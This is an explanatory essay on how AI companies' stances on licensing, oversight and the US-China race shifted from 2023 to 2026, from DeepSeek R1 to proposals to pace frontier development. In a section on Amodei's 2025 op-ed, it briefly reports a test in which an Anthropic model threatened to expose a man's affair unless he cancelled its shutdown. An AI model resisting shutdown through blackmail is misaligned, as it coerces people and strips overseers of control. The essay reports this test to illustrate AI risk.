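On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, then a little-known Chinese company, released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. To train it, DeepSeek had the model write several answers to the same question and scored them by fixed rules, such as checking whether a sum was correct. It then adjusted the model towards the answers that scored better than the rest. This avoided the expense of training a separate model to judge the answers. DeepSeek let anyone download the model.

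The cost attracted even more attention than the performance. DeepSeek had reported that training V3, the model from which it built R1, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800s. In its technical report, it put the cost at $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

The $5.6 million figure was for the final training run of V3, and DeepSeek said that it left out earlier research and experiments. It also excluded the cost of buying the chips, staff wages, and the further training that turned V3 into R1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a sixth more computing than V3. Many people compared the figure with an American company's whole budget, which includes research, chips and wages.

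Still, R1 was unusually efficient. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained it with about a fifth of the computing OpenAI had used for GPT-4 two years earlier. A month after R1, Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 3, which used nearly ninety times as much computing as R1 and scored about the same on Epoch AI's index.

Investors reacted a week later, on 27 January, when Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value because they feared that efficient models would reduce demand for its chips (Liu and Widder, 2026, *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*). Stanford HAI puts the temporary fall across large American technology companies at more than $1 trillion.

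Officials and executives quickly used R1 to support arguments they were already making. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, told his colleagues that people were calling R1 a "Sputnik moment" for AI, after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957, and he wanted more bipartisan work on AI. David Sacks said R1 proved Trump was right to revoke Biden's order, which had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". This inference was weak because OpenAI had released o1 under the same order, and o1 still scored slightly above R1 on Arena.

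On X, Altman called R1 "an impressive model", welcomed the new competitor and promised to bring forward some of OpenAI's releases. He also wrote that computing power now mattered more than ever, the opposite of what investors had concluded that day. He may have been right, because people tend to use more of a technology when it gets cheaper, as he argued to the Senate in May. But opponents of his data centres could have cited R1 just as easily.

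One well-known appeal to the race with China came too early to be a response to R1. On 21 January, one day after the model's release and before markets had reacted to it, Alexandr Wang took out a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* telling Trump "America Must Win the AI War". Wang's company, Scale AI, sold data and services to AI developers and the Pentagon.

Liu and Widder compared official statements and online discussions of DeepSeek in the United States and China over the following months, and found contradictory interpretations even of its chips. American officials saw DeepSeek's use of Nvidia's H800 as evidence that export controls had loopholes and needed tightening, while Chinese state media said it showed the controls had failed. Chinese engineers on the question-and-answer site Zhihu were less triumphant, because DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software. Liu and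 Widder argue that governments use claims about a race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite those measures as proof that the race exists.

### What R1 could have caused

R1 came out 179 days after Altman's *Washington Post* essay, so it cannot have triggered the change in OpenAI's main argument. There is also little reason to think he was anticipating it. The two signs of foreign ambition he cited, China's goal for 2030 and Vladimir Putin's remark about ruling the world, both date from 2017, so he could equally have used them when he asked for licences.

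The gradual improvement in Chinese models fits the order of events better. The gap was closing throughout 2023 and 2024, and a week after the essay, Andreessen Horowitz wrote that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up". Altman may have noticed the same trend, which would have made his argument more believable but would not explain why he attached it to requests for power plants.

R1 strengthened talk of a race that had already begun. People warning about China, who before January 2025 had to point to plans or to models few Americans had tried, could now name a product that had briefly wiped $600 billion off one company's market value. OpenAI cited R1 in a March filing as a reason for lighter rules, and Altman mentioned DeepSeek to senators in May. Because the administration changed on the day R1 was released, it is impossible to say how much of this new emphasis came from the model.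 Liu and Widder note that the talk has continued since R1, with each major Chinese release prompting people in Washington and Silicon Valley to ask who is winning.

R1 and its successors also changed what American companies did. By 2025, models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were setting the standard for open models, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write in The Wire China that this had already led American companies, including OpenAI, to reconsider their policies. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, which anyone could download and alter. A company gives up more by giving away a model than by mentioning China in a filing, so the release is better evidence that the competition was real. However, competing for customers and developers is very different from struggling for the survival of the free world.

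### Whether China is racing towards AGI

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue that China is a serious competitor in AI but is not trying to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI). They write that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is close, that the country's leaders have not made it a national target, and that the government mainly wants businesses to adopt AI so that the economy depends less on cheap exports. In their view, there is a race to AGI, but it is between American companies.

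Chinese policy documents mostly suggest that the government is not racing to build AGI. The AI+ Initiative, its main plan for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government also has not gathered the country's scarce computing power in one place, as it probably would if it were pursuing a single decisive project. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as racing in other directions, partly because of Beijing's priorities and partly because of the constraints they face.

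Those constraints complicate the argument. Chinese companies have fewer advanced chips because the United States refuses to sell them more. A developer that cannot buy a hundred thousand of the best chips will concentrate on efficiency and practical uses whatever its ambitions, so its behaviour is little evidence of what it would do with more chips. The absence of a Chinese Manhattan Project is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the United States does not have one either. American companies are pursuing AGI with private money, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said that they want to build it too.

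Abiri records that in October 2018 Xi Jinping told officials that China must occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the Bank of China's announcement of a 1 trillion yuan investment and a report that Beijing had advised its leading AI experts to avoid travelling to the United States. This evidence shows that the Chinese government considers AI strategically important, but not that it is aiming for AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's account of its priorities remains more convincing, although their evidence is about the state and is weaker on what Chinese companies might do if they had the chips.

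He and Heeks found the same division when they reviewed the academic and policy literature on an "AI cold war". People who accept the idea emphasise that the same AI systems can serve both civilian and military purposes. Critics say the idea exaggerates China's abilities and promotes the commercial interests of technology firms and defence contractors.

The competition with China is real, and lobbyists can exploit it. In a Brookings discussion, a speaker named Edelman said that some people on both sides "absolutely see this as a race", but that Americans rely on the idea too much because it is simple. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that it was "an open secret" in Washington that attaching the word China to a proposal would get it done. This is exaggerated, since the fair-use request failed, but the argument can be useful to lobbyists even if it doesn't always work.

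Talk of a race may also help to bring one about. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold. Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its Action Plan, which opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. A Chinese participant at the conference complained that this opening made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

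## Companies that faced the same pressures and spoke differently

An American AI executive could believe in a race with China and still support safety rules. Between October 2024 and October 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued both that democracies must beat China to powerful AI and that the law should bind companies like his own. Anthropic faced the same president and Chinese rivals as OpenAI and also depended on investors' money, so those pressures alone can't explain why OpenAI stopped asking for licences. The other large companies are also useful comparisons, because each faced the same events with a different business to protect.

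### Anthropic: a hard line on China and a request for rules

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy, since it also makes propaganda and surveillance more effective. He therefore proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, build powerful AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. The coalition would gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it, until its rivals preferred accepting the same bargain to competing. This went further than Altman's essay of three months earlier, since none of Altman's four demands was for military superiority.

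On 31 October, five days before the presidential election, Anthropic published *The case for targeted regulation*, which urged governments to act within eighteen months. Anthropic wanted the law to make developers publish a policy stating which dangerous capabilities would trigger which safeguards, along with risk evaluations for each new generation of models. It also wanted a way to check that what developers published was true. It preferred a federal law but wanted states to legislate if Congress was too slow.

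Anthropic also answered the objection that regulation would help America's adversaries. It conceded that any regulation imposes some burden, but argued that quick tests could clear harmless models without further delay, and that the required security measures would make American technology harder to steal. Anthropic had voluntarily followed a similar policy since September 2023, so complying with the law would have been easier for it than for a competitor with no such policy.

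Three months later, Amodei took a calmer view of DeepSeek's R1 than most people in Washington. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year, and that V3, the model underneath R1, was behind the best American models by a factor of about two. On those estimates, it would be no surprise if a Chinese model cost an eighth as much to train as year-old American ones. He put the cost of training Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars. An eighth of $40 million, for example, is $5 million, close to the figure that had alarmed investors.

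Amodei worried more about what China could do with millions of chips. He expected AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could buy enough chips to build it, he thought, China might devote more of its AI to military uses and take a commanding lead. Otherwise, the United States and its allies would lead for a time, and might stay ahead because AI can help build better AI. He concluded that export controls mattered more after R1, and that the government should also ban exports of the H20 to China.

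This argument, like the one in Aschenbrenner's essay, holds only if powerful AI comes soon and then improves quickly. But Amodei was more careful than Aschenbrenner about whom he was opposing. He wrote that he did not see DeepSeek's researchers as adversaries, and that he wanted to keep China from gaining military dominance but not from developing better medicine.

Anthropic's talk of a race grew at about the same time as OpenAI's. Anthropic's August 2024 letter on SB 1047 did not mention China, but by January 2025 Amodei was writing whole articles about keeping chips from the country. Something the two companies had in common may well explain why both talked more about the race, but it doesn't explain why only one of them kept asking for binding rules.

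### The moratorium and the accusation from the White House

In June 2025, while the Senate was considering the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, Amodei opposed it in the *New York Times*. The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* quotes him calling it "far too blunt an instrument". He expected AI to change the world within two years, and thought the moratorium would stop states from acting when there was no national policy to replace their laws. He wanted a federal standard requiring developers to disclose how they test their models and what they do about the results. Once that standard existed, it could override state laws.

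Amodei combined calls for oversight with talk of a race with China in the same article. To show the danger of AI, he described a test in which Anthropic's newest model threatened to reveal a man's affair unless he cancelled plans to shut it down. He also praised Trump's restrictions on chip exports and wrote that the government should be able to "beat China" and build safe AI.

*This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason, argued that Anthropic would face less competition if Amodei got the policies he wanted. David Sacks, a much more powerful critic, made the same charge in October, after Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described AI in a post as a "real and mysterious creature". According to Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, Sacks replied that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated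 regulatory capture strategy" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy".

The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas. Amodei published a longer statement a week after Sacks's post, and Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) presents it as a direct response.

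*A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025) listed Anthropic's work with the administration, including a $200 million defence contract, and quoted JD Vance with approval. But Amodei did not withdraw any of the company's positions. He defended its support for SB 53 by pointing out that Anthropic had helped to propose the law's exemption for smaller developers and that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers. He answered the argument that state laws would give China the lead by saying that the real risk was selling China chips it could not make itself.

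He added that Anthropic was the only frontier developer to restrict sales of its services to companies under Chinese control, at the cost of "significant short-term revenue", though he gave no figure. Still, a company that only wanted to sound patriotic would not have needed to turn customers away.

This episode is a fairly good test of the claim that companies stopped asking for licensing out of embarrassment. Altman's critics in 2023 were mostly investors and academics, while Anthropic's was an official who advised the president on AI. If an accusation of regulatory capture were enough to silence a company, it should have silenced Anthropic. The test is imperfect because Anthropic's demands had also shrunk. In 2023 it wanted outside testing before release, but by 2025 it was mainly asking for disclosure, which is easier to defend than a licence.

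### Microsoft moved with OpenAI

Microsoft reversed itself at least as clearly as OpenAI did. Nine days after Altman's first testimony, Smith (2023) endorsed Altman's call for licences in *Governing AI* and described how they might work. A developer would notify a new regulator before a large training run, assess the model for dangerous abilities, have staff and outsiders test it, and pass several checkpoints before release. The regulator could start with a threshold based on computing power and later switch to one based on capabilities. Smith wrote that society should not leave such matters to the "good judgment and self-restraint" of developers.

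Smith also wanted to license the data centres that run these models. Their operators would have had to meet security standards, sometimes check who their customers were, and perhaps report unusually large uses of computing power. Microsoft would have had to comply, but it would also have benefited, because developers could no longer have used cheaper data centres that fell short of the standard. Smith expected several suppliers to qualify and would have let developers build their own data centres.

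He repeated the request to senators in September 2023. In his written testimony, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, Smith (2023) supported a bipartisan proposal for a licensing regime under an independent body. Quartz (2023) reports that he called licensing "indispensable" in high-risk cases, compared it to a driving licence, and said a company could not make a model available "until you pass through that gate".

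When Ted Cruz asked about prior approval in May 2025, Altman called it "disastrous". Smith, sitting nearby, agreed and said the country had to be "very careful not to have these pre-approval requirements", according to Lima-Strong. Smith's wording was milder than Altman's, but his position had changed more, because he had earlier set out in writing how one such requirement, a check that models must pass before release, should work.

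His argument about adoption changed much less. In 2023 he told senators that Germany invented the printing press but the Dutch and the English were the first to embrace it fully, and that countries that adopt a technology quickly often do best. In 2025 he used the same idea to explain how to beat China. About 4 per cent of the world's people live in the United States and 18 per cent in China, he said, so the winner would be the country whose technology the other 78 per cent adopted. Microsoft sells cloud services to many of those people.

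Microsoft could pay for its data centres from its own profits, so a shortage of capital doesn't explain its reversal well. Its stake in OpenAI may explain it better. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, backed OpenAI's position both when it called for oversight and when it later talked of a race with China, so the two companies' reversals don't seem independent.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

On 4 February 2025, Google removed a list of prohibited uses from its AI principles. The list, adopted in 2018 after employees protested against a Pentagon contract, had ruled out building AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. In a post explaining the new principles, Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika described a global competition for leadership in AI and said that "democracies should lead". The change came two weeks after both Trump's inauguration and the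 release of R1, so the timing doesn't establish whether either prompted it. Unlike OpenAI's reversal, which concerned what the law should require, Google's change relaxed a limit it had placed on itself, making it easier to sell AI to armed forces.

Hassabis himself changed less. In May 2023 he, Altman and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In early 2025 he was still proposing an international research centre for AGI, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, and an inspectorate like the IAEA. He called DeepSeek's work the best he had seen from China but said it contained no new scientific advance.

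In its filing the following month, Google nonetheless asked the administration to override state laws on frontier models. Perhaps the head of a laboratory can say things that a company's lobbyists would not. An international inspectorate is also easy to support when no government is about to create one, and the same doubt applies to Altman's support for an international agency in 2024.

Meta had not asked for licensing, so it had no request to withdraw. It joined the voluntary safety commitments that the White House announced in July 2023, but it opposed rules that would restrict open models, and Yann LeCun attacked the companies that wanted licences. This position suited Meta because it gave its models away, and a developer that lets anyone download and alter a model can't easily promise a regulator how people will use it.

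Meta's main reason for defending open models shifted from competition and small businesses under Biden to China under Trump. In March 2025, Meta told the administration that America needed open models to win. But in July, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which of its most advanced models it released openly. China had not become a weaker competitor in those four months, so Meta's use of the race argument seems to have depended more on its product strategy than on its view of China.

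That same month, Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice on AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft agreed to sign. Trump's officials did not administer the code, so Meta's resistance to rules was not simply a response to them.

### Nvidia: selling to China in order to beat it

Nvidia never shared the fears behind the calls for licences. At the September 2023 hearing, its chief scientist, William Dally, told senators that uncontrollable artificial general intelligence was "science fiction, not reality", according to Tech Policy Press's transcript. He accepted that AI services in high-risk sectors might need stricter licensing, which would have applied mainly to Nvidia's customers. He also said that "no nation and certainly no company controls a choke point to AI development", although the US had introduced export controls on chips eleven months earlier on the assumption that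 it did control one.

Nvidia's sales to China were about $17 billion in the year to January 2025, or 13 per cent of its revenue. When the administration restricted exports of its H20 chip to China that April, Nvidia warned that it could lose up to $5.5 billion on unsold stock and purchase commitments. In May Jensen Huang called the export controls a failure. By his argument, selling chips to China would help the United States win the race, because Chinese developers who could not buy American chips would buy Huawei's instead, and software written for Huawei's chips might then spread around the world.

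Huang made the most extreme version of the argument in November 2025, when he told the *Financial Times* that China was going to win the AI race. He softened this within hours, saying that China was "nanoseconds behind" and that America could win by racing ahead and attracting the world's developers.

He and Amodei disagree mainly about how soon China can make good chips in large numbers. If Huawei can soon replace the chips Nvidia is barred from selling, a ban gives up a market and gains little time. Amodei thought Huawei could not, writing in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that its best chips were substantially less capable and that there was no notable cluster of them outside China. Both men have a commercial interest in their positions. Nvidia loses sales when the government tightens the controls, while Anthropic, which makes no chips, may face weaker competitors.

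The dispute also depends on what counts as winning. At a conference in September 2025, Sriram Krishnan of the White House said he measured American success by market share, Axios reported. By that measure, every chip sold to China counts as progress. Amodei told the same conference that such sales were "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, who runs Nvidia's competitor AMD, accepted controls on the most advanced chips but wanted American technology to spread. Axios concluded that the race had become an "all-purpose card" that people could use to support almost any position.

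### What changed inside OpenAI

OpenAI went through several upheavals that its rivals did not, and any of them might help to explain why it moved further than Anthropic.

The best-known crisis began on 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. He returned within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board. The new board was formed as part of his return, so it probably constrained him less. But the crisis did not start his retreat from licensing, because he had told a business summit the day before his dismissal that governments should regulate AI later.

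Next, in May 2024, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI. They had led a team working on how to control AI more capable than people, and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He left about ten weeks before Altman's essay on democratic and authoritarian AI, so his departure could have contributed to it. He may equally have left because the company had already changed, as people often do.

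The departures may have done more to widen the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic than to change OpenAI's position alone. Leike joined Anthropic the same month, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, followed in August. Each move left OpenAI with one fewer senior person likely to object to a softer line on oversight, and gave Anthropic one more. That August, after OpenAI opposed SB 1047, two researchers who had already left the company, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, complained publicly that Altman had called for regulation and then opposed it when a real bill appeared.

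Chris Lehane probably made OpenAI's message about China blunter, but there is no sign that he invented it. Lehane, a political strategist who had worked in Bill Clinton's White House and at Airbnb, joined OpenAI in 2024 and was running its global policy by that autumn. Altman's essay and Kwon's letter on SB 1047 already contained the main argument, and the harsher language about China came in Lehane's own filings and letters from March 2025 onwards.

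OpenAI was also changing its legal structure, under which a nonprofit controlled the company and capped investors' returns. In October 2024, it raised $6.6 billion on terms that let investors ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years. In December it proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation, which may weigh a public mission against profit. On 5 May 2025, three days before Altman's second appearance in the Senate, it announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, and it completed the change that October. OpenAI's main argument had already shifted by the time of the 2024 fundraising. The new structure might have made OpenAI less willing to accept costly rules afterwards, but Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation and kept asking for them.

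In a May 2015 email released through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman suggested starting an AI laboratory. He doubted that anyone could stop the technology and thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He added that the project would "aggressively support all regulation". Altman was therefore combining talk of a race with support for regulation before OpenAI existed, and the rival he had in mind was American.

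In a deposition for the lawsuit in October 2025, Sutskever testified that before the board crisis he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. That dispute was about trust and management, not licences. The best-known documents from the case concern OpenAI's founding, control and money, and none records a decision to drop licensing or to begin talking about China.

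### The reasons OpenAI's leaders gave

Altman has mainly attributed his change of mind to learning more about how government works. He gave that reason at the TED conference in April 2025, when an interviewer asked whether he still wanted the safety agency he had proposed to Congress. He said he no longer thought it was quite the right policy. This was his first clear disavowal of the agency, about four weeks before he gave a similar reason at the Senate hearing. He still wanted outside tests for very advanced models, though he suggested that the companies might design the testing system themselves.

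Altman also suggested that experience had been reassuring. In Lima-Strong's transcript, he tells Senator Klobuchar that OpenAI had once feared trouble if its models were not completely accurate, but that "users are smart" and had learned when to rely on them. By then, more than 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week. This experience is a fair reason to worry less about chatbot mistakes, but it only weakly supports giving up licences, because he had told senators in 2023 that he wanted them for later and far more powerful models, which nobody had yet used.

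He did not say those later models had become safe. In October 2025, on Andreessen Horowitz's podcast, he said most regulation probably had a lot of downside, but that extremely capable models, and only those, probably deserved careful safety testing. This is close to the exemption he offered in 2023, except that he no longer mentioned a licence. His fear of the technology seems to have changed less than his fear of how officials would respond to it.

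Altman may have sincerely lost faith in a new agency, since Congress had passed no general law on AI in the two years after his first testimony. But Anthropic responded to the same delay by supporting a state law in the meantime, while OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and asked for relief from state laws before any federal standard existed. Doubts about Congress can't explain OpenAI's position unless it also had some further objection to state regulation.

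Marcus offers a less flattering explanation, that Altman is "phenomenal at reading the room" and tells people what they want to hear. The 2025 hearing partly supports this. Altman agreed with a Democrat who favoured risk-based regulation and with a Republican who opposed prior approval, but he told Maria Cantwell, who wanted NIST to set standards for AI, that he didn't think they were needed.

The table compares the companies' positions up to the end of 2025. The way they talk about a race with China closely matches their business interests, but their positions on oversight do so less. OpenAI and Anthropic differ on oversight even though they sell much the same product and depend on similar investors.

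| Company | Main business interest | Stance on oversight | Stance on China |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Selling access to its models; raising money and building data centres | From licences in 2023 to voluntary federal testing and relief from state laws in 2025 | A rival that America must outbuild |
| Anthropic | Selling access to its models, mostly to businesses; raising money | From outside testing before release to compulsory disclosure, with state laws as a backstop | A rival to deny advanced chips |
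| Microsoft | Selling cloud services and software worldwide; its stake in OpenAI | From detailed licensing proposals to opposition to pre-approval, with continued support for NIST | A rival for customers in other countries |
| Google DeepMind | Google's advertising and cloud businesses; its own models and chips | Hassabis for international oversight; Google for existing regulators and federal preemption | A competitor, but rarely the main argument |
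| Meta | Advertising; wide use of its open models | Never asked for licences; opposed limits on open models | The reason America needed open models |
| Nvidia | Selling chips, including to China | Rules for high-risk uses; opposed tighter export controls | A market to keep, so that the world builds on American chips |

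## September 2026: the same executives ask for a slower pace

In September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models, and Altman and Hassabis backed him the same day. Spending on data centres was still rising and Chinese developers were close behind, so neither pressure seems to have been enough by itself to keep executives talking about a race. The administration's influence is harder to judge, because its attitude to AI's dangers had begun to change four months earlier.

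### The White House tightens its own controls

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. It gave access only to a small group of partners, such as banks and large technology firms. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chairman Jerome Powell soon called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about the model, according to O'Brien's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026).

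By May the White House was considering a formal government review of new models before release, an idea that Trump's officials had mocked when the Biden administration pursued it. Google, Microsoft and Musk's xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models. Officials opposed Anthropic's plan to offer Mythos to about 120 companies instead of 50, Platformer reported. Tina Nguyen of The Verge, quoted in The Week's *AI*, gave three reasons for the change. Mythos had "spooked the national security apparatus", other countries were writing their own AI rules, and David Sacks had lost his post as Trump's AI adviser in March.

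Trump still worried about China. He was due to sign an order on 21 May but cancelled the event, telling reporters that America was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". The delay reportedly followed calls from Sacks and other industry leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026).

He signed a narrower version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. Under the White House order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have strong enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other partners. Participation is voluntary, and one clause bars the government from using this part of the order to create a compulsory licence.

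Ten days later the Commerce Department used export control law to require a licence anyway. Anthropic had to get one before giving any foreign person, even an employee working in the United States, access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. One of the two legal grounds for restricting the American company's models was the risk that the technology would reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

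The letter is an imperfect measure of how concerned officials were about safety, because the administration was also fighting Anthropic over a Pentagon contract. When Trump signed the June order, Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute warned O'Brien that officials might "weaponize" their discretion against companies such as Anthropic. The Commerce Department withdrew the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert.

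The administration treated OpenAI more gently. In late June it asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 at first to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI complied but said it would have preferred to release the model another way. When the limits ended in early July, a White House official denied giving any approval and said none was necessary, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). Altman had told the Senate a year earlier that prior approval would be "disastrous", and his company had now gone through something close to it, though no law required it.

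### From compulsory tests to a slower pace

Anthropic still used race rhetoric that spring. In a May essay about the United States and China in 2028, it wrote that democracies "must lead in AI development" and should avoid helping the Chinese Communist Party catch up. On the day the essay appeared, Bessent said that America and China would set up an AI safety protocol, but that this was possible only because America was ahead, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

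The company's warnings about AI itself also grew stronger. On 4 June it published a report on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Six days later, Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay that compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings*. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted Trump's order to go further and require tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The Commerce Department's letter arrived two days after the essay, so the letter cannot have prompted his request.

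Hassabis made his own proposal that summer, for a body that would design and run tests of frontier models in areas important to national security. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers largely police themselves. He expected the industry would probably have to pay for the body's expensive staff and computing power. Huang was more worried about excessive fear of AI. At a meeting of G20 ministers in North Carolina, he warned that the "worst outcome" for a country would be to miss AI's benefits and fall behind.

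On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They also wrote that no company or country wanted to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the technical and political tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask anyone to use them.

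The letter had 1,171 signatories, and the number later passed 1,300, according to IFP. Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and Meta AI's chief scientist.

OpenAI also changed its position. In March 2025 Lehane had proposed only voluntary cooperation. A few days before Amodei's September essay, he wrote that the company was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements, including common tests, independent assessments and rules on reporting incidents. He also promised to support international methods for deciding when development should "slow or stop", according to Huamani's *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

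### Nine hours on 12 September

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposes a three-step plan. In the first step, each frontier company would admit a team of outside evaluators, with access similar to an employee's, to check its safety practices and report incidents. The evaluators would examine the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to this step immediately.

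In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Amodei thought the companies would need the government's help, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. In the last step, democratic governments would try to reach verifiable agreements with authoritarian ones. He wrote that pacing did not mean halting training.

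Musk reposted the essay an hour later with the words "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12.30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier", and Hassabis added his support at 7 p.m., according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Other executives responded over the next few days. The table lists the positions that Huamani and Berkowitz report.

| Executive | Supported | Rejected or left open |
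|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Embedded evaluators, limits agreed among democracies, talks with authoritarian governments | Any slowdown longer than America's lead over China |
| Altman | Pacing, embedded evaluators, cooperation between companies | How much slower development should be |
| Musk | Amodei's essay as a whole | The details |
| Hassabis | The essay's "direction" | Details that "need working through" |
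| Nadella | "Deliberate pacing" and embedded evaluators | Control by "a handful of entities" |
| Zuckerberg | Each company choosing a safe pace for itself | A coordinated slowdown |
| Huang | Each company waiting until it is confident in its product | New laws or regulations |

The supporters agreed on less than the headlines suggested. Altman wrote that AI progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because monitoring and safety cases (documented arguments that a system is safe) have significant costs. A company could fit that description by doing more safety work, without accepting any limit on its models.

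They also disagreed about who should judge whether a model was safe. Amodei wanted independent evaluators and a role for governments. Musk had told *The Economist* that summer that officials without deep technical knowledge would find it hard to decide whether a company should release a model. He preferred to let competitors examine it for a week or two. Hassabis's standards body would fall between the two. People could endorse the essay in a sentence on social media without resolving this disagreement.

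### How much of the race argument survived

The essay kept a central part of the race argument. Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by the length of American companies' lead over authoritarian regimes, "chiefly the Chinese Communist Party". If they slowed down more, he argued, Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead and endanger national security.

Amodei thought that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time for safety research. But based on its own tests that spring, the government had estimated America's lead at about eight months. On that estimate, democracies acting alone could not gain even one extra year without losing the lead. They would need to widen it, for example with export controls, or persuade China to slow down as well.

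American companies may be able to slow down for longer than their lead over China suggests. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would also slow China, partly because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. If American companies delayed their next models by six months and Chinese progress stayed the same, an eight-month lead would shrink to two months. If the delay also set Chinese developers back three months, the lead would be five months. The plan therefore depends partly on how much Chinese progress relies on American models, which nobody has measured well.

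This was only a partial reversal for Amodei, who had combined warnings about China with requests for oversight since 2023. He now accepted a slowdown, but the rivalry with China limited how long it could last.

Altman's earlier position was further from a call to slow down. In 2024 he had presented American leadership as the only alternative to an authoritarian future. He now wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". He seems to have meant competition between American companies, though, so the remark does not show what he would do if China refused to slow down.

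Opponents of the plan invoked the AI race more freely. Berkowitz reports that Sacks and other prominent Silicon Valley figures spent that Saturday arguing that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. Two days after the essay appeared, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press.

### The November outline

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned his plan into an outline for legislation with five principles: compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing itself. The speed limit would require a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government would also be able to block risky training.

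In June 2025 he had accepted that a federal disclosure standard could override state laws. He now wrote that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. He also did not want compliance with the federal law to protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. In March 2025, OpenAI had asked for protection from both state laws and liability.

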